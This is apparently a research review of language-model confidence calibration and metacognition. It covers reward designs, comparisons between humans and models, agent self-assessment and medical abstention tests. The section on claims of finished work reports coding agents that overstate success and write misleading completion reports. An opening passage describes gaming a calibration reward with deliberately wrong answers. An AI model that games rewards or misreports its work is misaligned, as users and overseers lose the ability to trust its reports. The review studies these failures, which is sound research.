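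A reward for calibration alone would be easy to exploit, because a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state 0% confidence and avoid any penalty. With some penalties, this strategy can still pay off when correct answers are also rewarded. Under a logarithmic penalty, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and states 50% confidence expects a reward of 0.50 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. Under the Brier penalty, the 50% answer has an expected reward of 0.25, so it beats the deliberately wrong one. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that Damani and colleagues did not show concrete evidence of models exploiting such loopholes on practical datasets when training rewarded both correctness and calibration.

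They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several passages, and tested it on that dataset and six others.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets: calibration error | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
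| With the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The penalty made the model's confidence much better calibrated and reduced its accuracy only slightly. On the unfamiliar sets, its calibration error was less than half that of the ordinarily trained model, but still large.

Some of the improvement on HotpotQA may have come from noticing that evidence was missing. The researchers had removed one or both of the relevant passages from two thirds of the questions, and the gaps were often noticeable. A separate classifier trained on the ordinary model's answers did almost as well on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. On the other datasets its AUROC fell to 0.58, so training one model both to answer and to state its confidence seems to transfer better. After training on mathematics, however, the classifier did better on mathematical questions, with an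 AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for the model trained with the penalty.

The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Removing this analysis raised its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model with ordinary training to write such an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward therefore improved calibration much more than the analysis did.

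On unfamiliar questions, the trained model still sometimes had high confidence in contradictory answers. For instance, it might give Sydney 80% on one run and Canberra 70% on another. A newer method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the Brier score, but takes into account the confidence the model states during its reasoning as well as at the end.

### Rewarding accurate self-judgement

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* aims mainly to match stated confidence to output consistency, with smaller roles for accuracy and calibration. The model writes a confidence score for each sentence of its answer, and the researchers compare the score with how consistently the model makes that claim across samples. They then ask the model what share of its scores it thinks are close to the mark. If m is the true share and m̂ is the model's estimate,

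Z = 1 − (m̂ − m)²

When a response's scores match consistency better than average, training multiplies that part of the learning signal by 1 + Z. If 80% of the scores in such a response match, the multiplier is 1.99 for an estimate of 70% and 1.64 for an estimate of 20%. Below-average responses get no multiplier, so a model cannot benefit from correctly judging that its scores are poor.

The researchers trained on 2,000 factual questions from one dataset and tested on ten datasets, including mathematics. They scored from 0 to 1 how well confidence matched consistency.

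| Model | Before training | Without the multiplier | With the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

The largest reported improvement over standard reinforcement learning, 63%, was for Qwen, for which training without the multiplier failed to transfer and slightly lowered the average score. For Llama, the improvement was about 9%. With the multiplier, both models scored at least 0.81 on every dataset.

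This broad transfer fits the finding by Yax and colleagues that consistency is the signal that generalises. But a high score does not mean the answers are right, and the researchers caution that better self-assessment is not the same as broad metacognitive awareness.

### Evolving models that say whether they know

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models to say whether they know an answer. They asked the model a trivia question in one prompt and, in a separate prompt, asked whether it knew the answer. The reward depended on both replies.

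| Answer to the question | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 |

If a model has probability p of answering correctly, its expected reward is 2p for claiming to know the answer and 1 for claiming not to. Claiming to know therefore gives the higher expected reward only when p is above 50%. Deliberately answering wrong never increases the reward, because a claim not to know receives 1 whether or not the answer is correct.

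Because the reward depended on two separate prompts, Park and colleagues used an *evolution strategy* instead of the usual gradient-based training. They made many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy on both prompts, and shifted the original weights towards the changes that scored well. They then repeated this from the new weights.

They measured the result with a version of d′ that counts "yes, I know" as a hit when the model's answer is right and as a false alarm when it is wrong. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, this rose from 0.20 to 0.93 after training. The published figures imply that the model said yes on 58% of the questions it got right both before and after training, while its rate of saying yes on those it got wrong fell from 50% to 23%. Its accuracy barely changed, so the improvement was in its self-reports. Four other small models finished between 0.89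 and 1.02, close to the 0.94 of GPT-5.2, which had no such training. However, these four also became more accurate on the trivia questions. Qwen2.5 3B, for example, went from 36% to 51%, which may account for some of the increase in its d′.

The improvement carried over to a single prompt that Qwen2.5 3B had not trained with, which allowed it to reply "I don't know". With this prompt, the share of questions on which the model appropriately answered or abstained rose from 60% to 78%.

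A second test of transfer used questions about invented events, which could not have appeared in the model's original training data. Park and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 1.5B half of the questions and answers, then gave it their usual training on trivia. Its d′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They conclude that the model consults its internal state rather than relying on familiar terms in the question. But learning half the questions would have made only those questions familiar, so the model might have recognised them without judging whether it could recall the answers.

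On the same test, the share of questions on which the model's yes or no matched whether its answer was right fell from 54% to 49%. The model got 51% of the questions right, so it could have reached 49% by always saying no. Together with the d′ of 0.65, this implies that it said yes to very few questions, so the apparent gain rests on a handful of replies. The model would need a different threshold for saying yes before its self-reports on the new facts were useful.

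### A new ability or a new connection

Training could create a new ability to judge answers, or it could connect a signal the model already has to what it says and does. Liu and colleagues list how post-training affects metacognition as an open question. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) tested the second possibility in Llama 3.1 8B.

If the signal already exists, a model's stated confidence should be somewhat related to its uncertainty before any special training. The study compared the model's stated confidence with how widely it spread its probability over the options when it answered the same question separately. The two were more closely related than expected by chance, even in the pre-trained model. The relation strengthened after instruction tuning and again after fine-tuning.

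If the model already has a signal of its own accuracy, training should also transfer between its actions and its reports of confidence. The researchers fine-tuned the model on a version of the Delegate Game, which taught it only whether to answer or pass. Its stated confidence also improved, even though the training included no confidence ratings, so the improvement is hard to explain as learning to produce better-looking numbers. By contrast, Steyvers and colleagues found no transfer between rating confidence and comparing questions. This may be because deciding whether to answer one question resembles rating confidence in it more than choosing between two questions does.

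Finally, the researchers found that after training, the activations at the point where the model reports its confidence contained more information about its uncertainty over the answer. Altering the activations along relevant directions changed the reported confidence but left the accuracy of the answers mostly intact, which shows that the reports depend on those directions. To show that training strengthened this dependence, one would also need to make the same change in the model before training and find a smaller effect.

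Other work supports the idea of a missing connection between models' internal signals of correctness and the confidence they state. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* found that linear probes separated right answers from wrong ones in seven of eight models, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.88, while the models' average stated confidence stayed at about 95% to 99%. It then trained models to state the confidence a probe read from their activations. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* examines whether a larger model uses the same internal directions for different confidence-related behaviours. Shared directions would explain why training on one behaviour can improve another.

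Park and colleagues found that the largest 10% of their weight changes produced about three quarters of the gain in Qwen2.5 1.5B. This could happen if training made small adjustments to an existing mechanism. But other kinds of training may concentrate their effects in the same way, so this result alone is weak evidence that the model already had the ability before training.

On balance, the evidence favours the view that training connects a model's confidence estimates to an existing signal, at least for uncertainty between possible answers. The ICML study compared confidence with that uncertainty, not with whether the answers were correct, so a model could produce the same result and still be confident in its wrong answers.

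### Confident errors on unfamiliar subjects

These experiments show that developers can teach models to express uncertainty through numbers, decisions and admissions of ignorance, but not that models can learn to detect confident errors outside the subjects they were trained on. A higher AUROC on a new subject is not enough to show this, because the model may only have become better at flagging answers it was already undecided about.

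A direct test would use questions from a new subject on which the model gives the same answer every time. The researcher would measure whether training lowered confidence in the wrong answers more than in the right ones. If it did not, better use of the model's own uncertainty could not solve the problem. A developer could then collect answers marked right or wrong in the new subject, as Yax and colleagues' results on arithmetic suggest, or have the model check its answers against an outside source. For example, a travel assistant that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia would benefit more from checking an atlas than from further training in expressing doubt.

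## Comparisons between models and people

People are often sure of wrong answers too. Several groups of psychologists have given people and models the same tasks to compare how accurately they judge their own performance.

### Estimating a score before and after a task

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies comparing people with the free versions of popular chatbots. In the first two, 502 people predicted the results of American football games and 106 predicted Oscar winners. In the other three, 164 people guessed what drawings showed, 110 answered trivia questions and 110 answered questions about life at an unnamed university. Each chatbot did the drawing task 30 times and the two question tasks 100 times each.

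In the last three studies, participants estimated their total score after a short practice round and again at the end. Nobody told them which of their answers in the main round were right. The table shows the average estimate before and after, with the actual score in brackets.

| | Drawings (out of 20) | Trivia (out of 22) | University (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 → 12.9 (12.4) | 11.2 → 9.7 (11.5) | 18.0 → 16.7 (15.5) |
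| ChatGPT (GPT-4, then GPT-4o) | 13.2 → 16.1 (12.5) | 17.1 → 17.2 (13.8) | 22.7 → 22.9 (16.3) |
| Gemini (1.5 Flash, then 2.0 Flash) | 10.0 → 14.4 (0.9) | 14.8 → 16.5 (9.8) | 17.8 → 20.2 (16.7) |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5, then 3.7) | – | 14.1 → 15.1 (16.2) | 18.9 → 20.3 (19.3) |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | – | 14.8 → 13.7 (13.2) | 18.0 → 17.5 (14.1) |

Cash and colleagues conclude that people learn about their performance from doing a task and that most of the models they tested do not. Gemini got about one drawing in 20 right, then raised its estimate of its score from 10 to more than 14. The average error in ChatGPT's estimates for the drawings rose from 1.5 to 3.7. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a summary for general readers, reports that only the people appeared able to adjust.

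Haiku's estimates became more accurate in both studies that included it, but people's average error clearly fell only on the drawings, from 2.95 to 2.36. On the university questions, their improvement could have been due to chance (p = 0.07). On the trivia, their average estimate was nearly right at first but then fell below 11, the score they could expect from guessing.

The models' failure is still striking because their answers and confidence ratings were presumably in the context window (the text a model can take in at once), whereas people had to remember how the task had gone. A model could have made a better-informed estimate just by adding up its ratings.

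Standardised effect sizes exaggerate the difference between models and people. They divide the average gap between estimate and score by how much that gap varies, and 100 runs of one model vary much less than 100 people. Before the main round on the university questions, ChatGPT overestimated its score by 6.4 and people overestimated theirs by 2.5, but the effect sizes were 3.28 and 0.45. Comparing mean estimates with mean scores can also mislead, because individual overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Before the trivia, people's mean estimate was only 0.4 too low and Sonnet's was about 2 too low, but the average size of the error was 3.5 for people and 2.2 for Sonnet.

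The models' AUROC matched or beat people's in 24 of 28 comparisons, although both often did poorly. On the trivia questions, people's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and Sonnet's was 0.65. Steyvers and Peters point out that Cash and colleagues did not control for accuracy, which affects AUROC.

All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may estimate their scores better. But Liu and colleagues describe another study in which leading models did not get better at predicting their own success as they became familiar with a task, and reasoning models predicted no better than others.

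### Predicting what people will remember

A judgement of learning is a prediction of whether one will remember something. *Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory* (Huff and Ulakci, 2025) studied these judgements with confusing sentences such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house". Each followed another sentence that either fitted it or was about something else. 78 people rated how memorable each confusing sentence was, from 1 to 10, and later tried to recognise the 22 they had read among 44. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o rated each confusing sentence 100 times with each kind of preceding sentence.

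The researchers measured how steeply people's memory performance rose with the ratings. The table gives the slopes for people and for GPT-4o, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Preceding sentence | People's ratings | GPT-4o's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | 0.167 (0.018 to 0.316) | 0.045 (−0.159 to 0.248) |
| Unfitting | 0.104 (0.005 to 0.202) | 0.027 (−0.090 to 0.143) |

None of the three models had a slope reliably above zero. However, the study does not establish that people predicted better than GPT-4o, because in both contexts each one's slope lies within the other's interval. The data therefore do not support Huff and Ulakci's conclusion that monitoring item by item is a uniquely human ability.

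The tasks also differed. Each person predicted their own memory and could take into account that they had struggled with a sentence. The models predicted the memory of strangers and never took a memory test. Huff and Ulakci acknowledge this difference, though Liu and colleagues describe the study as one in which models predicted their own memory. *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others*, a review, treats predictions about one's own memory and about other people's as different judgements, and notes that researchers know much less about predictions for others. It would be fairer to compare the models with people who are also predicting what strangers will remember.

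*Towards a psychology of machines* (2025), a companion paper by Huff and Ulakci, reports that language models' ratings of such sentences do predict human memory in the aggregate. The item-by-item result covers only three GPT models from the first half of 2024 and may not hold for newer models.

### Describing one's own decisions

In *Worth the Weight*, Cash and Oppenheimer had models and 436 people choose between homes that differed in six features, then report how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers checked these reports against the choices. GPT-4o's reports were significantly less accurate than people's, but in a second study, the reports of the newer models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate as people's.

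How impressive GPT-4o's self-reports are depends on how well people know the weights they give to different factors in their own choices. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, the weights people said they gave to features of schools had average correlations of only 0.34 to 0.54 with the weights implied by their choices. GPT-4o reached 0.54 when Plunkett and colleagues asked it about preferences it had learned from examples. But people do better in some studies. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* found that people were often highly accurate about how they had chosen, and more accurate than informed observers.

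As with the preferences that Plunkett and colleagues studied, accurate reports do not show that GPT-5 has privileged access to how it decides. An outsider could use its choices to estimate how much weight it gives each factor, or come close by guessing what most buyers want.

### How human and model confidence compare

Steyvers and Peters see a similarity in how confidence may arise in people and models. The psychologist Asher Koriat proposed in 2012 that the more the candidate answers that come to mind agree, the surer people feel. Researchers estimate a model's confidence similarly, by asking it a question repeatedly and measuring how much its answers agree. However, the researcher does this sampling and the model has no access to its other answers, whereas in Koriat's theory the person does the sampling. The parallel is closer for the estimators that Yax and colleagues trained, which tracked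 the consistency of a model's outputs after a single pass over the question.

According to Steyvers and Peters, models also translate words such as "likely" into percentages much as people do on average. But they are worse than people at separating a speaker's belief from their own. For instance, if a user writes that Tom thinks Sydney is probably the capital of Australia, a model's estimate of Tom's confidence may shift towards its own confidence in that claim.

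Some comparisons measure confidence differently in people and models. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* found that both experts and models were right more often when they were more confident. The experts rated their own confidence, while the researchers calculated each model's confidence by comparing how predictable two abstracts were to it. The result shows that the models had information about how likely they were to be right, but not that they could report it.

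Language models also resemble people in being overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier and found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the *hard-easy effect*.

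Any system whose confidence responds too weakly to difficulty can be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. Suppose a system's confidence always lies halfway between 70% and its true accuracy. Its confidence will be 80% on questions it gets right 90% of the time, and 55% on those it gets right 40% of the time. Finding the same pattern in people and models is therefore weak evidence that they produce confidence in the same way.

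Michael and colleagues also asked models to guess when a person of a given age and sex would die, and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They calculated the true chance from US life tables. Reasoning models had an average confidence of 53.5%, close to the average true chance of 54.2%. Ordinary models had an average confidence of 66.5%, but their average true chance was 52.8%. However, a model can do well on this task by estimating the life tables and working out the probability, so the task measures its uncertainty about someone's death rather than about the limits of its own knowledge.

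People and models may differ more in what training can improve. Steyvers and Peters report that fine-tuning can improve both calibration and sensitivity in models. In people, they report that training can improve calibration, but that there is no evidence it improves sensitivity. An earlier draft of their paper cited a 2019 study as evidence that training does improve people's sensitivity, so the contrast may not be settled.

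### Functions that a standard model lacks or has in another form

A standard model's weights do not change while people use it. If it names Sydney as the capital of Australia and a user corrects it, the correction can influence the rest of that conversation, but the model may make the same mistake in the next one. A person would have a good chance of remembering the correction. Steyvers and Peters note that people's confidence can also help them learn.

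People also learn roughly what they are good at from experience. Someone who keeps losing geography quizzes, for example, learns to doubt their knowledge of geography. A standard model does not remember how it performed in earlier conversations, but developers can partly supply this memory and other missing functions.

| Function in people | Context window | Stored memory | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
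| Remembering past performance | For one conversation, if it includes the results | Across conversations, if someone marks the answers | Gives a general sense of which questions the model gets right |
| Learning from each error | Until the conversation ends | Whenever the program retrieves the correction | Lasting, but usually in batches |
| Feeling of knowing | Little help | Little help | Can connect an existing signal to what the model says and does |
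| Effort felt as a cost | A stated limit on tokens | Little help | A penalty for long reasoning |

A model can have a record of what it did earlier and still use it poorly. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), most models made no mistakes identifying items they had imagined earlier. But the chatbots that Cash and colleagues tested often made poor use of their experience when estimating their scores.

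*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes how people's response times reflect a feeling of knowing, the sense that an answer is in memory. A faster response indicates a stronger memory when people recall the answer, while a longer search indicates a stronger feeling of knowing when they fail to recall it.

The familiarity signals in Claude and Gemma serve some of the same functions, since they arise before the answer and affect whether the model attempts one. But a standard network does about the same amount of computation for each token, so it does not retrieve a well-known fact faster within a single step. Something like a longer search can appear only over many tokens, as when a reasoning model tries several answers. These studies do not test the experience claim, which includes whether the model feels anything.

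Effort is often unpleasant for people, which gives them a reason to stop or ask for help. Ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers gives a model no such reason. A length penalty can train the model to use fewer tokens, but the developer sets the size of the penalty in advance, while a person's sense of effort changes with tiredness and with how the work is going.

### People are not an ideal standard

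Koriat argued in 1997 that people infer what they will remember from cues, rather than simply looking inward to see how well they know it. Cash and colleagues explain that some cues belong to the material, such as how hard a word is to memorise, and others to the circumstances, such as an item's position in a list. *Mnemonic* cues come from a person's own processing, such as how easily an answer came to mind. *The Self-Reference Effect in Metamemory and the Role of Beliefs* reports that even font size affects people's predictions.

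These cues can mislead. People expect related material to be easier to remember, but Huff and Ulakci found in earlier experiments that closer relatedness stopped improving memory once the preceding sentence fitted.

Cash and colleagues think that chatbots almost certainly lack mnemonic cues, because these cues depend on feelings. Their argument assumes that a cue must be felt to be useful. But Gemma's stated confidence drew on an assessment it had computed while processing the answer. That assessment is a cue from its own processing, whether or not any feeling accompanied it.

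People also misstate the causes of their behaviour. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair far more often than the leftmost, but nobody gave position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain themselves with common-sense theories, and so give the same explanations an observer would. Blandfort and Pawar's results with models were similar, since a model's predictions of its own habits fitted other models about as well as they fitted the model itself.

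Test conditions can also make people look better than they are. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* found that people did reasonably well on tricky statements when they could reread them, but worse than a range of models when they could not easily do so.

A model that infers its confidence from familiarity may still be monitoring itself, since people also infer confidence this way. Similarly, a system can give a false explanation of one decision and still have some self-knowledge, as people do. But the fact that people make similar errors does not make a model's reports more accurate, and Cash and colleagues stress that similar results can come from different processes.

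Comparisons also depend on whether a cue is specific to the person or model using it. How easily an answer comes to mind varies from person to person, so it can indicate that someone knows an obscure fact. Ashuach and colleagues found that models have very little information of this kind about their own answers. A comparable test in people would measure how much better they predict their own errors than someone else with similar knowledge can predict those same errors.

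## Self-assessment in agents, medicine and everyday use

An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It can spend an hour on a task before anyone finds out it has failed, so its user wants a reliable estimate of its chance of success before it starts and an accurate report of the result when it stops.

### Predicting success on longer tasks

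Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, put a price on overconfidence. They offered models nine programming jobs in a row. A model earned $1 if it accepted a job and succeeded, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and got nothing if it declined. The results of earlier jobs stayed in its context window. The researchers chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them, which makes the average profit per job

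profit = 0.5a − 0.5b

Here a is the share of feasible jobs that the model accepts, and b is the share of infeasible jobs that it accepts. A model that accepts every job or declines jobs at random earns nothing on average. A model that accepts 70% of the feasible jobs and 30% of the infeasible ones would earn an average of 20 cents per job, and one that accepts all the feasible jobs and no infeasible ones would earn 50 cents.

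GPT-4.1 barely changed how many jobs it accepted, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the jobs by the fifth offer, and its profit rose, even though its confidence separated feasible from infeasible jobs no better than before. Its confidence estimates were therefore informative from the start, but they were too high for that information to affect its decisions.

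The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates. With these stakes, a job is worth taking if the chance of success is above 50%. If a model overestimates every chance by 25 percentage points, it will accept a job it has a 35% chance of completing, because it estimates the chance at 60%, and will lose 30 cents on average. Barkan and colleagues had to turn off extended reasoning in this experiment because a reasoning model could have completed the job before deciding whether to take it.

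In another experiment, ten models worked on 499 real software problems and estimated their chance of success after every action. The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each problem, but the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, but it also rose gradually on the ones they failed. Their estimates were therefore most informative early in the task. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

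In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a separate agent, built on the same model, judge work on 100 harder software problems at different stages. The table shows the average estimates.

| Model | Actual success | A quarter of the way through | Three quarters through | Finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
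| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell during the work and recovered once the patch was complete. The fall was about the same for patches that eventually worked and patches that didn't, so it would have been a poor reason to stop an agent early. Perhaps half-finished code looks doubtful whether or not the approach is right.

Reviewing a finished patch can also make an agent overconfident. On one task, an agent that had seen only the problem estimated a 45% chance of success because a particular setting would be hard to identify without outside documentation. An agent that reviewed the patch thought the logic was sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. For all three models, estimates made before starting the task distinguished successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished patch did, but with 100 tasks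 these differences could be due to chance.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its confidence in the patches. In one case it found that other code would drop the field a patch was meant to add, and gave 25% where the ordinary reviewer had given 85%. Claude's confidence fell by an average of 16 points for failed patches and 8 for working ones, which suggests that the search helped it tell them apart (p = 0.09). GPT-5.2 Codex's confidence fell by 12 and 11 points, so it had become more pessimistic about both kinds of patch, and a developer could get better calibration by rescaling its original ratings.

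Claude's confidence rose over the course of a task in Barkan's experiment and fell in Kaddour's. One likely reason is that Barkan's agents rated their own progress within the same conversation, where Khullar and colleagues found that models rate their work too highly. Kaddour's judges read another agent's record and had instructions to look for signs of confusion. The model versions and tasks also differed.

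### Claims of finished work

An agent usually ends a task by writing a summary of what it did, and many users read only that summary. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents often leave requested work incomplete and commonly write misleading reports about it.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorted false claims in coding agents' reports on their own work by type. Overstated success accounted for 235 of them, or 69.3%, though this doesn't show how often agents make false claims. In one case, an agent had to give database tables the same indexes whether the tables were new, rebuilt or recovered. It announced "All tasks complete" after two tests passed, but the tests couldn't establish that, and in some cases its code stopped before it created the indexes.

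Other reports contradict the agent's own record. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with logs of their work. In two of its three kinds of task, the logs contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. In four of those nine, the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form. The logs contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These agents' admissions of failure were therefore more reliable than their claims of success, which needed checking.

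An agent may falsely claim to have completed a task for reasons other than poor self-monitoring. It could often check whether a program ran, for example, by rereading its log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* suggests that training may reward the appearance of completion. If graders can't easily tell finished work from unfinished work, a report that admits gaps may score lower than one that claims everything is done. The study did not test this explanation, but it notes that OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. If the explanation is right, better internal confidence signals would not be enough to prevent false claims, because the agent would still have learned not to report those signals.

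### Debates that both sides expect to win

Models can also become more confident during an argument. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had models debate each other and state their chance of winning at each stage. Since only one side can win, the average over both sides should be 50%. The actual average rose from 72.9% at the start to 83.3% by the closing statements.

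To test whether models overestimate their chances because they underrate a particular opponent, the researchers also had each model debate a copy of itself. Average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When they told the models that the odds were 50%, confidence started at exactly 50% and rose to 57.1%.

One debater may have good reason to become more confident after a strong rebuttal, but its opponent should then become less confident. If both become more confident, some of the rise may be advocacy, since a model that has been arguing for one side may keep doing so when asked for the odds. To separate advocacy from misjudgement, a researcher could give the transcript to a fresh copy of the model with no side to defend. In either case, a user who argues with a chatbot should not treat its growing certainty as evidence that it is right.

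### What models believe about their own abilities

The agents above overestimated how well they would do on particular tasks. Variengien (December 2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked models to estimate their own scores on the Epoch Capability Index, a general scale of model ability, and found that recent models underestimate themselves. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores. When the prompt did not identify them, models could also name their family but not their version.

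Variengien then gave the models web access and the ability to run code so that they could test themselves, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the changes came from the models inferring their training cutoff and assuming they were a model released after that date, rather than from their performance.

Variengien calls these "quick experimental results", so the details may not hold up. The proposed explanation is that a model's picture of itself comes mainly from training text about earlier models, and little from the millions of difficult tasks it practised on. That would explain why a model much stronger than its predecessors underestimates its abilities. It is also compatible with overconfidence on single tasks, because a model can underestimate both its general ability and the difficulty of a given bug.

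Models also cannot reliably tell which events they know about. This matters in finance, where analysts test a forecasting method by applying it to past data. A model asked to predict the inflation rate for June 2023 may remember it instead. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify what they remember, using 2,226 dated facts about US prices, interest rates and the economy. In one prompt, the model had to choose the right value from a short list. In another, it also had to choose between "I know this value" and "I do not know this value".

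GPT-5 chose correctly on 76% of the facts used to measure knowledge, but claimed to know only 38%. These figures exaggerate the difference. The first covers 1,340 facts, leaving out those that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, while the second covers all 2,226. On the 1,340 facts alone, the published counts imply that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45%. Guessing would also get about 27% right. If GPT-5 guessed whenever it didn't know, the share it knew would be

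(0.76 − 0.27)/(1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.67

A difference of about 22 points remains. Some of it may reflect reasonably low confidence, because picking Intel's closing price from four options takes less knowledge than recalling it.

GPT-5's claims about its knowledge were informative, as it was right on 95% of the facts it claimed to know and 61% of those it said it didn't. But an analyst who kept only the facts it said it didn't know would still have kept some that it remembered. Among these facts, GPT-5 was right on 75% of those dated before its knowledge ran out in late 2024, compared with 33% of later ones. Llama 3.3 70B instead overstated its knowledge. It claimed to know about events up to early 2023, although its accuracy fell to chance for events after mid-2021.

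Analysts often try to avoid this problem by telling the model to answer as if it were an earlier date. With that instruction, GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, going from 76% to 75%. The model was arguably doing as it was told, since someone on that date would not have known the outcome. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) proposes having the model first write a short statement of its cutoff date. A drop in claims of knowledge is not enough to show that this works, because accuracy on later events should fall too.

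### Medical questions without an answer

Griot and colleagues built MetaMedQA to test whether language models indicate when they lack the information to answer a medical question. According to *Medmarks* (2026), the test has 1,373 multiple-choice questions, based on a set of medical licensing questions. Some are malformed or ambiguous, and others concern fictional medicine. Every question includes the options "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer".

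*Jev in Medicine* (2026) gave the test to two recent models, Jev and GPT-6 Sol. The table shows each model's accuracy for each kind of correct option.

| Right option | Questions | Jev | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medical answer | 1,096 | 86.5% | 94.6% |
| "None of the above" | 115 | 53.9% | 73.9% |
| "I don't know or cannot answer" | 162 | 10.5% | 8.6% |

GPT-6 Sol knew more medicine but was no better at recognising unanswerable questions. Of these, 100 were about an organ that doesn't exist. On those 100, Jev chose a medical answer 52 times, "None of the above" 38 times and "I don't know" 10 times. The 38 "None of the above" answers count as failures, although Jev may have detected something wrong with the options. Most of its other errors can't be explained this way. On the remaining 62 unanswerable questions, it also chose a medical answer 52 times.

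Jev's statements that it didn't know were rare, but 17 out of 18 were correct. The coding agents' reports of failure were also rare but reliable.

GPT-4o, an older model, chose "I don't know" for 3.7% of unanswerable questions when it wasn't warned that some questions had no answer, and for 44% to 52% when it was. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) removed either the correct answer or necessary context from 100 medical questions and told models that one option covered such cases. Claude Opus 4.8 chose that option about 80% of the time, whether the answer or the context was missing.

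So models can recognise many faulty questions, but often don't unless the prompt says that a question may be faulty. Such a warning may also make a model abstain on questions that it could have answered. The second study cannot show how often that happens, because it gave the warning only with the altered questions. A hospital would need to know, because it could not tell in advance which of its patients' questions had answers.

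### How people respond to a model's confidence

Even an accurate confidence rating helps only if people understand it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* and found that they interpreted confidence percentages in several incompatible ways. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One said that high confidence meant the system had already "double-checked", so there was no need to check again. Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

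The researchers then showed 5,151 people in the US a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer was right for some participants and wrong for others. Most also saw a confidence indicator, such as a label reading "high" or "low" or a figure of 85% or 30%. People who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for low confidence. The difference in ratings between right and wrong answers was the same size, so the indicator influenced people about as much as whether the answer was correct. Both effects were small, and people have less reason to think hard about a screenshot than about a question of their own.

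Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator made no significant difference to their trust. But trust dropped further if the indicator had shown high confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that developers may therefore prefer cautious indicators. Lowering every rating equally would reduce the drop in trust without helping users decide which answers to check.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that people saw made-up answers as more confident than refusals. Participants also did not infer that a system that sometimes refused was more confident in the answers it did give, although this would be true of a system that refuses when unsure.

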